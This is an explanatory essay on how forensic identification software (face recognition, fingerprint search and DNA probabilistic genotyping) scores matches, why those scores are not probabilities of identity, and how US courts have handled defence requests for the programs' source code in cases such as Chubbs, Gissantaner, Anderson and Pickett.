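# Closed Scoring Methods in Forensic Identification Software: Why They Are Hard to Audit

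## What identification software reports and what is withheld

Forensic identification software compares a trace of an unknown person with samples from known people and returns a number, a ranked list of names, or both. The trace may be a face on a surveillance recording, a fingerprint, or a swab containing several people's DNA. Police use the results to find suspects, and prosecutors present some of them to juries. Private companies write much of the software and often treat its scoring methods as their property. Defendants, scientists, developers and judges disagree about how much of these methods must be disclosed and who should see them.

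The Government Accountability Office's *Forensic Technology* (2020) reports that US federal agencies rely mainly on three kinds of program: face recognition, fingerprint and palm print search, and probabilistic genotyping, which models DNA mixtures statistically. Face and fingerprint programs compute a similarity score, which rates how alike two samples are by the software's own measure. Probabilistic genotyping produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence would be under two rival accounts of who left it. Neither number is the probability that a particular person left the trace, though people often read them that way.

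### How a face search works

A face search starts with the probe, the image of the unknown person. An officer or analyst chooses it, often from many frames of video, and may edit it before the search. In an affidavit on police practice dated 25 June 2021, sworn for defence lawyers, the researcher Clare Garvie described analysts pasting in a stranger's open eyes, mirroring half a face to make a whole one, and replacing the suspect's picture with that of a celebrity lookalike. Garvie points out that the algorithm gives the added material the same weight as the original.

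The software detects the face in the probe and aligns it. A neural network then converts all the pixels into a vector, a list of numbers that practitioners call a template. According to GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2021), the second of the two surveys, the network does this by multiplying and adding pixel values, and may not explicitly use the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose. An examiner probably could not recognise facial features, such as a chin, by looking at the vector.

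The system's operator has already converted every photograph in the gallery to a vector in the same way. The gallery is the stored collection of photographs, typically mugshots and, in some states, driving licence photographs. In the most common design, the software computes a similarity score between the probe's vector and each gallery vector, then sorts the results.

Two settings determine what a face recognition search returns, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025): the number of top matches to return, and the threshold, which is the score a gallery photograph must exceed to count as a possible match. Grother (2026) gives an example in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition algorithms. In his example, the eight best candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016.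 A human reviewer gets all eight if the threshold is zero, but only the top candidate if it is 3.0. Grother calls the first case investigation and the second identification, and notes that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

Police mostly search in investigation mode. If no threshold is set, the software returns a full list of candidates whether or not the wanted person is in the gallery. Agencies choose the length of the list. GAO gives a typical range of 20 to 100 candidates, with the FBI returning up to 50 and one state laboratory perhaps five. Garvie wrote in an earlier affidavit, dated 17 July 2019, that the New York Police Department's system produced 200 or more. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, has put that affidavit online.

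A person then looks through the list and decides whether anyone on it is worth pursuing. They may choose someone far down the ranking. Garvie cites a New York police document about a suspect whom police charged after the software ranked them 319th on the candidate list for similarity to the probe.

### Fingerprints and DNA mixtures

Fingerprint search works similarly. An examiner or an algorithm marks the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or divides, on the print from the crime scene. The system compares their types and positions with those of known prints, scores the similarities and returns a list of candidates. An examiner then decides whether the result is an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. GAO notes that the scores order the list but do not measure the strength of the evidence that two prints match, so examiners base their stated confidence on things like experience.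 The US Defense Forensic Science Center has a program, FRStat, that does attach a statistic to the examiner's comparison.

DNA mixture software interprets samples that may contain DNA from more than one person. A laboratory copies DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, and measures the fragments. A person normally has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, so a third allele suggests a second person. It is harder to tell exactly how many people contributed. Writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) explains that three alleles at one locus could have come from two people, if one person's second allele did not make it into the sample, or from three people who left one each.

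Probabilistic genotyping deals with this by simulation. The analyst supplies an assumption about the number of contributors. The program tries out a great many combinations of genotypes (a genotype is a person's pair of alleles at a locus) and weighs each by how well it would explain the measured profile, allowing for DNA that has degraded or is missing. The suspect's profile plays no part until those weights exist. The program then computes

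LR = P(evidence, if the named person contributed) ÷ P(evidence, if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead).

A ratio above 1 favours the first account, and a ratio below 1 favours the second. A simplified example shows how the ratios get so large. Suppose that at one locus the program puts 80% of its weight on the suspect's genotype, and that 5% of the population have that genotype. The ratio at that locus is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16. If the loci are independent, their ratios multiply, so ten loci like this one give 16 to the tenth power, about 1.1 trillion.

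In *Anderson*, TrueAllele, a program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, was used to analyze DNA on a swab from a gun. The state police laboratory had found DNA from more than one person on the swab but could not say whether any of it was the defendant's. TrueAllele returned a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Such a result also depends on the analyst, who, Bove records, enters hypotheses about the number of contributors, sets parameters for the degradation of the DNA and decides how many times to run the program.

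### Why a score is not a probability of identity

In July 2024 an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, sought a warrant for Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and Dillon sued. Good Morning America reported that, according to the lawsuit, face recognition software had found him to be "a 93% match". In the complaint in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say this figure does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man on the video. The complaint's claims about the investigation are allegations, but the technical sources agree that the figure is not such a probability.

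Every algorithm has its own scoring scale. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. An algorithm from the company Idemia gave 6803.72 and one from Paravision gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An older algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's.

Grother made the scores comparable by listing a false match rate beside each one. This rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above a given threshold. It was below 1 in 2 million for the Idemia and Paravision scores and 1 in 500 for the NEC score. Without some such conversion, a raw score means very little, even if it is written as a percentage.

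Even a known false match rate falls short of a probability of identity, because a search makes many comparisons. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* gives the standard formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone above the threshold. Each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the N comparisons are independent, all of them stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N, and so

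FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

Even with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, searching a gallery of 1,000,000 people for someone who is not in it will return one false candidate on average. About 63% of such searches will return at least one innocent person. If the operator loosens the threshold until the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, the average rises to 100 false candidates per search. To limit false candidates to one such search in a hundred, the operator would need a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million.

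Real galleries can be larger. The Florida system that produced Dillon's name held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU of Florida. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the same calculation gives about 38 false candidates per search, though it assumes that comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when a gallery holds several pictures of the same person.

The formula has other limits. NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by separate comparisons, and that some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. The false match rate also depends on the demographic groups of the two people being compared, so NIST's fuller version adds up a separate rate for each group in the gallery. Image quality affects the rate as well. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce high scores between different people,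 so a threshold chosen on good photographs may let through far more false matches on frames from a shop camera.

The chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on whether the wanted person is in the gallery. If not, every candidate is wrong, whatever the score. The following example uses the same gallery of a million and false match rate of 1 in a million, and assumes that the software never misses a person who is there. If half of all searches are for people in the gallery, two searches will produce on average one right candidate and two wrong ones, so a candidate above the threshold has a one in three chance of being the right person. If nine searches in ten are for people in the gallery, the chance is a little under one half, even though the threshold is the same. An unusually high score would improve the odds, but only someone who knew how often strangers score that high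 could work out by how much.

A likelihood ratio is easier to interpret because it has a defined meaning on any program, but it also needs a starting point. Multiplying the odds before the DNA evidence by the ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the other evidence leaves the suspect as one of 10,000 people equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that the suspect left it to about 9%. With a ratio in the trillions, the starting point hardly matters, but the result still depends on whether the model and the analyst's inputs were right, which cannot be determined from the ratio alone.

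Even careful writers misdescribe the numbers this software reports. Lux's *Facing the Future*, a 2020 article meant to help defence lawyers cross-examine face recognition analysts, wrongly describes the software as reporting the probability that a probe matches a database image. Bove writes that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the presence of the defendant's DNA, but every nonzero likelihood ratio is positive, and only a ratio above 1 supports it.

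### What is hidden, and who hides it

Disputes over this software often involve discovery, admissibility hearings and trade secrets. In discovery, the defence obtains material from the prosecution before trial. At an admissibility hearing, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Some US states apply the *Frye* test, from a 1923 case, under which the method must be generally accepted in its scientific field. Federal courts and many states use the *Daubert* test, from a 1993 Supreme Court case, under which judges consider general acceptance along with whether the method can be tested, its error rates, its standards and peer review. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from competitors. Developers invoke trade secrets to resist disclosure. A judge may agree, or may let named people see the material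 under a protective order.

"Secret software" can refer to any of eight things, and different parties hold them.

| What may be withheld | Who usually withholds it | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | Police and prosecutors | Know that there is anything to challenge |
| The score | Police | See how the software rated this candidate against the others |
| The scale | Developer | Tell whether the score is high or low |
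| The threshold | Police or laboratory | Estimate how many false candidates to expect |
| The version | Developer; police, if they keep no record | Connect a published test with the program in the case |
| Error rates | Developer; police or laboratory, for their own tests | Judge how often the tool is wrong |
| Training and test data | Developer | Judge whether the tests resemble the case |
| Source code | Developer | Check that the program carries out the method described |

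The most basic fact that can be withheld is that the software was used at all. Law360's *Facial Recognition Software Sparks Transparency Battle* reports that Detroit bought a face recognition system in July 2017 and that most residents learned of it only two years later, when researchers at Georgetown Law published a study. Prosecutors can also leave a search out of the evidence at trial. In 2015, a Florida analyst ran a face search in a fifty-dollar drug case and sent officers the name of Willie Lynch. Lux writes that the prosecutor did not put the search in evidence at trial and relied on the officers' identification of Lynch in court. An admissibility hearing therefore would have had no face recognition evidence to examine.

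Lynch's case also shows that a score can reach the defence and still be of little use. The software gave the match one star. In a 2019 affidavit held by NACDL, Garvie describes the score formats police see: a percentage such as "Match 96.03%", a decimal, a row of stars, or a whole number out of an unknown total, such as "535.000". Each agency's presets determine whether the user sees a score at all. According to ACLU of Florida, Lynch never got enough discovery before trial to challenge the system. Two years after the first affidavit, Garvie reviewed a criminal complaint based on a search of a system shared by police around Washington, D.C., and found no score, candidate list or information about the algorithm in it. Defence requests therefore tend to seek several kinds of information at once, as in the New Jersey case of Francisco Arteaga.

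The developer controls the score scale and can change it. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* mentions two successive submissions to NIST from the fingerprint vendor Innovatrics. At the same false positive rate, 1 in 1,000, the threshold was 2,422,541 in one and 0.916 in the next. A drop that large looks much more like a change of scale than the improvement the article takes it to be. Either way, an examiner who had learned to recognize a good score on the old version would have to learn again.

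Police usually set the threshold themselves, and they need not follow the developer's advice. Lux reports that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's Rekognition software to identify a suspect with a score of 96.03, when Amazon was recommending a threshold of 99.

The version matters because published accuracy figures apply to particular versions. Developers submit their algorithms to NIST as "black boxes", without details that would let anyone confirm that the police run the same program. GAO found that four face algorithms from a single vendor in NIST's results missed between 0.10% and 2.09% of matches. A police force can ask its vendor whether NIST tested the version it bought, as the FBI pointed out to GAO, but a defendant has no such standing with the vendor.

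Error rates are also missing for more ordinary reasons. Some measured error rates for police face recognition systems are public, but vendors are not required to submit their algorithms to NIST, and NIST's controlled tests leave out the person who reviews the list of possible matches. Some police agencies told GAO that they run tests closer to real conditions, but the results are hard to get outside the agency. Laboratories that want to publish their validation studies (tests of whether a method works for its intended use) may struggle to find a journal that will accept them.

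Developers may not want to reveal proprietary information about their training and test data. GAO adds that sharing the source of the data could put people's privacy at risk. That risk would remain even if developers had no commercial objection.

Source code has received the most attention in the DNA cases, where the parties have often already dealt with the other layers. In *Anderson*, the defence had the likelihood ratio, the algorithm, a log of code changes, and access to a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Cybergenetics withheld the source code, and the appeal court held that it was entitled to. "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device," Bove wrote, so a defendant who wants the code must seek it under the separate rules on what prosecutors must hand over. In the face recognition case, Lynch could not establish what one star meant. Source code would only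 partly explain a face recognition score, because much of the score depends on numbers the network learned in training, which a developer can store separately from the code.

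## The case for testing the software without seeing its code

Most American courts that have faced the question have let developers keep their source code closed. Developers, prosecutors and these judges argue that anyone can find out whether a program works by giving it samples with known answers, a procedure called black-box testing. A laboratory might mix DNA from three volunteers and run the mixture through the program. A low likelihood ratio for one of the volunteers is a false negative, and a high ratio for someone who gave no DNA is a false positive. Repeating the test many times gives error rates without anyone having to read the code.

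Such tests can catch faults that a code reviewer would miss. Reading code is a form of verification; it checks that a program correctly carries out its specification. A program can do this perfectly and still give misleading results, because the specification is a statistical model of how DNA mixtures behave, and the model may be wrong. A trial on mixtures whose contributors are known tests the model, the code and the laboratory's settings together. It also measures how often the answers are wrong, which is what a court most wants to know.

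### Mark Perlin's argument

Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and invented TrueAllele, takes the argument furthest. In *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software*, a set of slides for a law journal in Santa Clara, Perlin (2022) called source code "entirely irrelevant" to scientific testing, national standards and admissibility. A compiler turns the code into the application that laboratories use, so he argues that scientists should test the application. Companies can patent and publish the algorithm, which is the procedure the code carries out. Perlin adds that Cybergenetics lets defence experts test the application for free.

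Perlin calls defence requests to see the code the "source code gambit". In his account, lawyers who cannot show that the software is unreliable demand a trade secret that the company cannot release, hoping to get the evidence suppressed. Experts first ask to read the 170,000 lines of code, he says, then to have an electronic copy, then to run it, and finally to rebuild the whole system themselves. Perlin complains that they never mention testing the application on data, "which is how real scientists assess reliability".

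Perlin sells the software, and his account of the lawyers' motives is speculation. It is also hard to reconcile with a statement in the same slides that Cybergenetics has given defendants the code under suitable protective orders. The complaint about testing is harder to dismiss, because defendants have sometimes had the chance to test the software and have reported no results.

### *Chubbs* and the need to show need

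The California case of Martell Chubbs concerned the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. In 2012 a private laboratory found that Chubbs's DNA matched the main male profile on a swab from the victim, and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would have that profile. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs's lawyer, who said the DNA was the only evidence against his client, asked for the source code to question Perlin about the difference between the two results.

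The trial judge thought the right to cross-examine witnesses required disclosure of the code, and offered a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecution refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele result. The California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order in *People v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). The opinion is unpublished, so California's rules mostly forbid courts and parties from citing it, though it has influenced the wider debate.

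The judges held that a defendant must make a "particularized showing" that the code is relevant and necessary to the defence before a court considers a protective order. Chubbs's expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The judges also counted it against the defence lawyer that she evidently understood TrueAllele's method without having the code. They added that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle Chubbs to privileged material before trial. According to Perlin, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

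Jamieson's declaration was thin, and a judge could reasonably ask for more. But the test is hard to pass, because a defendant has to say what the code might reveal before anyone on the defence side has read it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22". They also object that many different programs can fit the same published method, and these may behave differently. In their survey of 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In New Jersey's *Pickett*, the court ordered disclosure, as Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) reports.

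Some courts have denied defendants access to more than the code. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* summarises a 2018 dispute over STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The appeal court told the trial judge to deny a defendant's motion for the source code, the program itself and the developer's internal validation studies. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for testing, because a defendant who cannot see the code needs some way to run the program.

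### *Gissantaner*: can the method be tested?

In Michigan, police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. An analyst concluded that three people had left DNA on the pistol. STRmix estimated that the person who left the least had contributed 7% of the DNA, or eight or nine cells, and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of that person being Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the evidence, questioning among other things whether anyone independent of the developer had tested STRmix adequately.

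In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) reversed that decision for the Sixth Circuit, holding that it had addressed the wrong question. The legal question is whether a method can be tested, and disputes about how well it has been tested usually belong in cross-examination. The studies do not need independent authors either, because a journal's anonymous reviewers also check the work. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development.

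Sutton cited a study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. STRmix wrongly favoured including them about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios. The Michigan laboratory had also tested its own copy of the software, including on a mixture with only 4% of the DNA from the smallest contributor. The trial judge had objected that the laboratory's supplementary data left out the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates for tests like these. Sutton thought any gaps were for the jury to consider.

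Later judges rely on *Gissantaner* when they refuse access to code, but the case does not settle whether testing is enough when the code is closed. Gissantaner's team had some access to STRmix's source code and could run its own tests. It had not used that access to undermine the software, and on appeal it did not object to the terms of access, so the Sixth Circuit did not have to decide the question.

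### *United States v. Anderson*

The Third Circuit did have to decide the question in *Anderson*. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification and two loaded magazines. Anderson was on parole, and prosecutors charged him with possessing a firearm as a felon. The DNA evidence against him was a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion from TrueAllele.

Perlin testified for the government at a two-day hearing, and two computer scientists, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews, testified for Anderson. The trial judge, Matthew Brann, ruled in 2023 that a jury could hear the TrueAllele evidence. Anderson then pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so no jury heard it. On 26 March 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling and a sentence of 78 months. Bove wrote in the court's opinion that TrueAllele "is reliable enough". The court was reviewing only whether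 Brann had abused his discretion, and the standard he had to apply was itself modest.

The government offered Anderson's lawyers the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and time on a computer running TrueAllele. The lawyers could, for instance, have used the 27,000 other profiles, which came from a university laboratory, to see whether any stranger got a high ratio for the mixture on the gun. The government also handed over testing records for the server that separates mixtures and for the program that calculates the ratios. The log of code changes listed updates and bug fixes.

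Bove concluded that the defence did not need the code as well. The legal question was whether the method could be tested, and in his view the code only puts the algorithm, which the defence already had, into a programming language. He suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the openly available code of other DNA programs, but that would not have helped much, since another program's code cannot show what TrueAllele's does. His main and stronger point was that the defence had the means to look for wrong answers. Perlin says in his Forensic Magazine article, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, that the defence tested nothing.

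The separate discovery rules that Bove refers defendants to may not help them. The main rule covers information that the prosecution team possesses, but a private company held this code. In *Chubbs*, Cybergenetics had refused to give its code even to the prosecutors.

Cybergenetics ran the data from the gun through five other programs, and Bove wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin's column lists the ratios. His 2022 slides give results from a similar comparison for *Chubbs* as logarithms, which the table converts to approximate ratios.

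| Program | Ratio in *Anderson* | Ratio in *Chubbs* |
|---|---|---|
| likeLTD, older version | 1,710 | 720 trillion |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 | 1.6 trillion |
| LRmix | 111 million | 5.4 billion |
| likeLTD, newer version | 2.56 trillion | 1.2 quintillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion | 95 quadrillion |
| STRmix | not run | 25 quadrillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion | 1.62 quintillion |

"Similar" is a generous word for the *Anderson* results. All of them point towards Anderson, but the largest is about ten billion times the smallest. If the other evidence had left Anderson as one of 10,000 equally likely people, a ratio of 1,710 would have put the probability that his DNA was on the gun at about 15%. A ratio in the trillions would have made it a near certainty. (The other evidence was in fact much stronger than that, since Anderson's identification was in the bag.)

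Perlin attributes the differences to some programs being more powerful than others. This explanation has some merit. *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) explains that programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix use the heights of the peaks in a DNA profile, while simpler ones ignore them. A program that uses less of the data should often produce a weaker result. But power cannot explain everything in the table, because LRmix gave a ratio about 48,000 times higher than Lab Retriever's in *Anderson* and about 300 times lower in *Chubbs*. The comparison is good evidence that the link to Anderson is not an artifact of TrueAllele, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 11.5 trillion.

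The government cited 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped write seven of those. Bove thought his involvement was of "little consequence" because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. One of the eight studies covered mixtures of DNA from up to ten people, more than the four whose DNA was in the mixture on the gun.

The remaining peer-reviewed study came from Virginia's state forensic laboratory. It was independent of Cybergenetics, but two of its three authors had written a paper with Perlin the year before. The journals' reviewers had no access to TrueAllele or its code. Matthews testified that this was unsurprising, since reviewers do not rigorously verify software. Brann accepted that this might be true, but replied that peer review was only one factor in the decision.

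The error rate that Bove quotes comes from the earlier Virginia paper, *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014) studied 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases. According to Brann, they compared 100 of the genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred with 10,000 random profiles, making a million comparisons that should not have produced a match. The false-positive rate was 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For ratios between 100 and 10,000, it was one in a million. Perlin put the rate for human analysts at between 2% and 6%.

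Perlin also gave a much smaller figure, one in 146 trillion, for the chance that someone whose DNA was not on the gun would match as strongly as Anderson. Brann refused to treat this as an error rate for the method. TrueAllele had calculated it for this one result, using the same mathematics that the defence was challenging. Bove repeats the figure as Perlin's estimate without mentioning Brann's reservation.

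A defence expert said that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Bove called the argument speculation because nobody had linked the average to a fault in TrueAllele. One of Anderson's experts had read TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, but identified no specific problem at Anderson's hearing.

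This is probably the best evidence in the case that seeing the code adds little, but it is limited. In *Ellis*, the court gave the expert less access than he wanted, and the protective order restricted what he could say about the code elsewhere. Anderson's lawyers could have asked for permission to use his findings but did not. It is therefore hard to know whether he found nothing or found something he could not discuss.

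Adams and Matthews declared that TrueAllele could not be considered reliable under well-established principles of software engineering. Bove answered that *Daubert* concerns acceptance in the relevant scientific field, which courts had defined narrowly in earlier cases, as "forensic identification" in one and "forensic geneticists" in another. He could not see where a wider definition would stop, since scientists in every field use software. He held only that falling short of engineering standards was no legal reason to exclude DNA software, and did not rule on whether those standards would improve it.

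The worry about limits is fair, but the choice of field largely decided the issue. Forensic geneticists can judge whether a model of DNA mixtures makes sense and whether its results look right. The defence asked whether the program had been built and checked properly, which is a question for software engineers.

FindLaw expects later requests for source code in the Third Circuit to face "stiff headwinds". McConnell, a lawyer who writes about expert evidence in product liability cases, found the opinion largely sound but was less sure about how it handled the source code. He pointed out that getting a different result from a test may not be the best or only way to challenge a program's output. He thought a protective order could have dealt with any commercial concerns.

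### Does secrecy reward innovation?

Unlike Bove, other judges have relied on trade secrecy. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeal court wrote that Cybergenetics could not market TrueAllele if it were available for free. Perlin made the commercial case more fully in a declaration for *Chubbs*. He said that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on the program and charged crime laboratories a base fee of $60,000 for it, and that a competitor with the source code could easily copy it. In later slides, Perlin adds that patents have given software little protection since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. He argues that if courts force developers to disclose their code, fewer companies will build such tools and more guilty people will escape.

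Siems and colleagues reply that judges have assumed this with little proof. Trade secret law serves partly to deter industrial espionage, but an expert who reads code under a court order is not stealing it. The law's other purpose is to stop competitors from profiting from research they did not pay for. Siems and colleagues think this danger is small in forensic software, because copyright already forbids wholesale copying of code and developers have to publish their general methods anyway to get the evidence admitted. They add that crime laboratories want software whose results courts will accept, so a company with a long record of favourable rulings has an advantage that competitors cannot get by copying its code.

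Cybergenetics advertises this advantage. Its *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty rulings admitting TrueAllele after a challenge, in seventeen states and five federal districts, and nine appellate decisions upholding admission. A rival with a perfect copy of the code would still have to validate it and defend it in court under a new name.

The history of the market supports the reply. Several DNA programs are free and have open code, but Siems and colleagues found only one state, Colorado, that had made considerable use of one, and it later adopted STRmix. STRmix's developers resist court orders to produce their code but let defence experts inspect it under tight restrictions. This limited disclosure has evidently not ruined STRmix, which Sutton describes as the market leader, with more than 45 American laboratories using it.

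Siems and colleagues go further and suggest that secrecy may misdirect innovation. Crime laboratories buy the software on the public's behalf, but they are rewarded for solving crimes and only indirectly for avoiding wrongful convictions. If outsiders cannot examine the tools, developers have less reason to compete on avoiding mistakes.

Their case is an inference from how one market developed. Nobody has measured whether disclosure reduces investment, and a competitor who saw the code could still borrow ideas that copyright does not protect. The developers' case has a similar gap, because Perlin's slides mention disclosures under protective orders but give no example of a competitor gaining from one. In *Chubbs*, the appeal court never examined the claim that disclosure would harm Cybergenetics. The company would have had to explain why a protective order was inadequate only if the defence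 had first proved that it needed the code, and the defence failed to prove this.

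## The case for letting the defence inspect the code

Defence lawyers, civil liberties groups and a few courts reply that testing is necessary but not enough. They distinguish the method from the program that implements it. Geneticists can assess TrueAllele's published method, but programmers had to turn it into 170,000 lines of code. The programmers made choices about how to treat the data, some of which a published description can leave out, and they may have made mistakes that the description would not reveal.

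*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, is the fullest statement of this view from a court. The judges also argued that testing has limits. A laboratory can check a breathalyzer against a blood sample because the blood has a true alcohol content, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, since it expresses uncertainty and depends on the model's assumptions. Tests on known mixtures can therefore show that a program's likelihood ratios favour the right people without showing that they favour them by the right amount.

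Suppose a correctly written program would give a suspect a ratio of 100, and a faulty one gives 100,000. If the suspect did contribute to the mixture, both programs pass a test that only checks whether the ratio is above 1. But if the suspect is one of 10,000 equally likely candidates based on the other evidence, a ratio of 100 means a probability of about 1% that the suspect contributed, and a ratio of 100,000 means about 91%.

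Large trials can catch some such errors. If a program calculates its ratios correctly, no more than about one non-contributor in 100,000 should get a ratio of 100,000 or higher, so a higher rate would reveal an error. For ratios in the trillions, nobody can run enough comparisons to check this directly. Reading the code can show whether the program calculates what its developer says it does, although it would not prove the ratio right either.

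### *State v. Pickett*

On the night of 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for that method. TrueAllele then linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask, but did not link Ferrara to anything.

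TrueAllele was new to New Jersey's courts, so the prosecution asked for a *Frye* hearing, at which Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the code, the outside software libraries it depends on, and the records of how Cybergenetics had designed, tested and corrected it. The trial judge refused. In February 2021 the appeal judges reversed that decision and required disclosure under a protective order. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," they wrote. In their view, intellectual property law is meant to stop competitors from stealing secrets, not to keep relevant information from a defendant.

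Perlin had estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code. The prosecution had offered to let an expert look at it in the prosecutor's office and take notes by hand. The judges reasoned that if the code was as hard to read as Perlin's estimate implied, this offer was not meaningful access. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run and test the code as well as read it.

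The New Jersey judges criticised the evidence that TrueAllele works. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had carried out 36 validation studies since 2009. Journals had published seven, of which Perlin was an author of six, and the seventh acknowledged his guidance. Perlin's declaration to the court cited "over thirty validation studies and publications" without mentioning his own part in them. The judges thought this pattern of authorship mattered, though Bove later gave much the same pattern little weight. They also thought the kind of review mattered. In 2016 a panel of scientists advising the US president had called for independent evaluation of whether DNA mixture programs correctly carry out their methods, and the judges found that nobody had ever done this for TrueAllele. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, also told them that the version used on Pickett's evidence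 was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

The judges also gave little weight to earlier court rulings. By then, eighteen courts had refused requests for independent review of the code. The Pennsylvania court in *Foley* was the first to rule on TrueAllele's admissibility, in 2012, when only two studies had been published, both by Perlin and colleagues. Later courts relied on *Foley* without looking further, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

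A defendant in New Jersey must still show a "particularized need" for the code. The judges listed four things for a trial judge to consider.

| Consideration | What satisfied the court in *Pickett* |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a rational basis for the order, including support from expert testimony | Adams's 24-page declaration, faults in other forensic software, and the lack of any study of the code itself |
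| How specific the request is | An itemised list covering the version used in the case, its design documents, test records and bug reports |
| How the court can protect the company's property | A protective order, as an Illinois court had used for STRmix |
| Anything else particular to the case | The lack of a true value against which to check a likelihood ratio |

The California judges in *Chubbs* had also demanded a "particularized" reason, so the two courts differ mainly in what they accept as one. Adams explained how he would use the code, which Jamieson had not done. More importantly, the New Jersey judges accepted faults in other programs as a reason to inspect this one. They pointed to New York's FST program, where a code review had exposed an undocumented step in the calculation, and to a breathalyzer whose manufacturer had been ordered by New Jersey's Supreme Court to disclose its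 code. The review of the breathalyzer code had also found significant errors.

The judges' use of STRmix as a third example was weaker. STRmix (2021) published corrections within two weeks, objecting that some of the briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. The prosecution asked the court to reconsider, arguing, according to Cybergenetics, that testing rather than code review had uncovered the problems in both STRmix and FST. The judges had already conceded this for STRmix late in their opinion, although its opening pages give the opposite impression. They maintained that code review had been crucial for FST.

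The state's Attorney General also had a fair procedural complaint. No court had heard Adams and Perlin questioned about whether the defence needed the code, and the Attorney General suggested sending the case back so that one could. The judges thought the written declarations were enough, partly because the prosecution had not asked for live testimony earlier. At oral argument the Attorney General conceded that disclosing the code would not harm the prosecution's case, and by then the two sides were mostly arguing about the conditions of disclosure.

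Results from DNA mixture software can still be admitted in New Jersey after *Pickett*. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court trial judge refused to exclude STRmix results, ruling against a side that included Tamar Lerer, the public defender who had argued Pickett's appeal.

### Twenty-four disputes and a circular demand

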